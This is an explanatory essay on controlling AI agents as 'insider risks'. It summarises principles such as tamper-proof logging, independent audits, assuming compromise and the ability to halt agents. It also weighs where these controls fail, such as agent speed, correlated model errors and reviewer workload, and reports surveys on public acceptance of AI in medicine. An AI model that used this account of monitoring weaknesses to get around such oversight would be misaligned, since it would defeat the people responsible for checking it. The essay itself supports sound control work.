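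Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, thinks that companies should control AI models much as they control powerful employees. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he borrows the term "insider risk" from corporate security, where it means someone whose legitimate access to a company's systems allows them to do damage. He argues that any capable agent with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, even if it isn't malicious.

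Companies already restrict their employees' access and keep records of what they do. The business adviser Mark Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, gives the example of a brilliant analyst who still can't sign for payments from the company's main account. How well someone does a job and how much authority they should have are separate questions. If this is right, even outperforming everyone in the company would not by itself earn an AI system the authority to act alone.

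Nadella sets out seven principles. He wants companies to use more than one model, so that none has to verify its own work, and to keep tamper-proof records of every meaningful action. They should continuously test the whole system, including how it handles attacks and edge cases. They should decide what a model can access, and any audit should be independent of the model. They should assume from the start that a model is compromised, and disclose failures. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Companies remain responsible for what their models do, whatever assurances the supplier gives.

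Some of these rules are stricter than those for employees, since few employers assume from the first day that a new accountant is working for a thief. Nadella also insists on access to a model's written reasoning, though he admits that it is not reliable evidence of what the model is doing. Microsoft has a commercial interest in such controls, since its *Achieving success with AI* (2026) promotes the company's product Agent 365 as a way to observe and govern agents.

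Limits on access transfer well from people to models. If the limits hold, an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whatever led it to try. Records and tests may work even better on models than on people. A company can log every action an agent takes without invading anyone's privacy, and can test it on thousands of practice cases without tiring anyone out.

Other controls rely on people being slow. Suppose a clerk makes 20 payments an hour, 40 hours a week, and an auditor checks the accounts every week. If the clerk starts paying the wrong supplier, the auditor will discover it after at most 800 payments. An agent that makes one payment a second, day and night, would make more than 600,000 in the same week. Even if a manager notices the problem and stops the agent within five minutes, up to 300 payments will have gone out. The company would also need an automatic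 limit on the number of payments.

Using many agents also causes problems. Requiring two signatures works because two people seldom make the same mistake, but two copies of a model often do. Nadella's advice to use different models helps only partly, since they also share many errors. Human supervisors can also run out of time. If 1,000 agents each refer one case a day to a person and each case takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 21 people.

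Controls that work through people's motives are the hardest to transfer to AI. Threatening to dismiss a model, for example, is unlikely to make it more careful. But some of these controls have substitutes. Banks often make traders take two weeks' leave at a time, because a stand-in may discover losses that a trader has hidden. A company could similarly hand an agent's work to a different model for a while, which might reveal problems even if the prospect of being checked did not deter the agent.

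Nadella's controls do less to prevent failures under novelty, because many of those failures involve actions the agent is authorized to take. The pilots who pulled the nose up in a stall were authorized to move the controls, and a doctor who mistakes a stroke for an ear problem is allowed to send the patient home. Stopping in the middle of a task is not always safe either. An agent that stops halfway through repairing a database may leave it worse than before. The principle of testing edge cases comes closest to dealing with novelty, but testers can include only the cases they think of.

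### What the public demands

Surveys differ on whether the public would accept parity, depending on the question asked. Given a direct choice, people tend to prefer a human even when the machine is equally accurate. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* cites an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis when a person would make it, compared with 26% when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was identical.

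*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked 13,806 patients in 43 countries who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate. Of those who answered, 72.9% wanted both to take part, with the physician making the final decision. Only 6.6% wanted physicians to diagnose without AI, and only 4.4% thought equal accuracy was enough for AI to diagnose without physicians.

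Some people prefer a human even when the human does the job less well. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of consultations before surgery, participants preferred a doctor with less accurate information to an AI system with better information. People may value human contact for its own sake in such conversations.

Accuracy matters more when people have to weigh several features of a service. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary clinic visits in which an AI system diagnosed a rash. This is how much each feature changed the probability that respondents chose a visit:

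| Feature of the visit | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI as good as a general practitioner (compared with worse) | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist (compared with worse than a general practitioner) | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist (compared with worse than a general practitioner) | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 |
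| Certified by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added about 13 points, less than having a clinician present did. By these figures, an AI working alone would have to be far better than a general practitioner to make up for most of the clinician's absence.

Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, found less attachment to human readers. They asked 181 people, most of whom had an eye disease, to rank different ways of having their eye scans read. Respondents cared most about the error rate and whether there was a second check, and least about whether the first reader was a person or a machine. They showed no clear preference between a human and an AI checker. Other patients may feel differently, since the respondents were subscribers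 to a charity's newsletter or visitors to its website, and about half of those who started the survey did not finish it.

Opinions on explanations depend just as much on the question asked. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 70.2% preferred an accurate system they could understand to a more accurate one they could not. But *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a British citizens' jury study in which 86% to 92% of participants put accuracy ahead of explanations in healthcare. The same participants preferred explanations in criminal justice.

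These questions are about average accuracy. A patient with unusual symptoms might accept that a system is as accurate as a doctor on average and still reasonably doubt that it is as accurate in their own case.

Outside medicine, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI clearly outperformed people at a lower cost. The survey did not include AI that merely equalled people, so it can't show how many occupations respondents would have supported automating at parity. They opposed automating some jobs, such as those of clergy, childcare workers and therapists, even when AI was better and cheaper, so their objections to AI in these jobs are probably not about its error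 rate.
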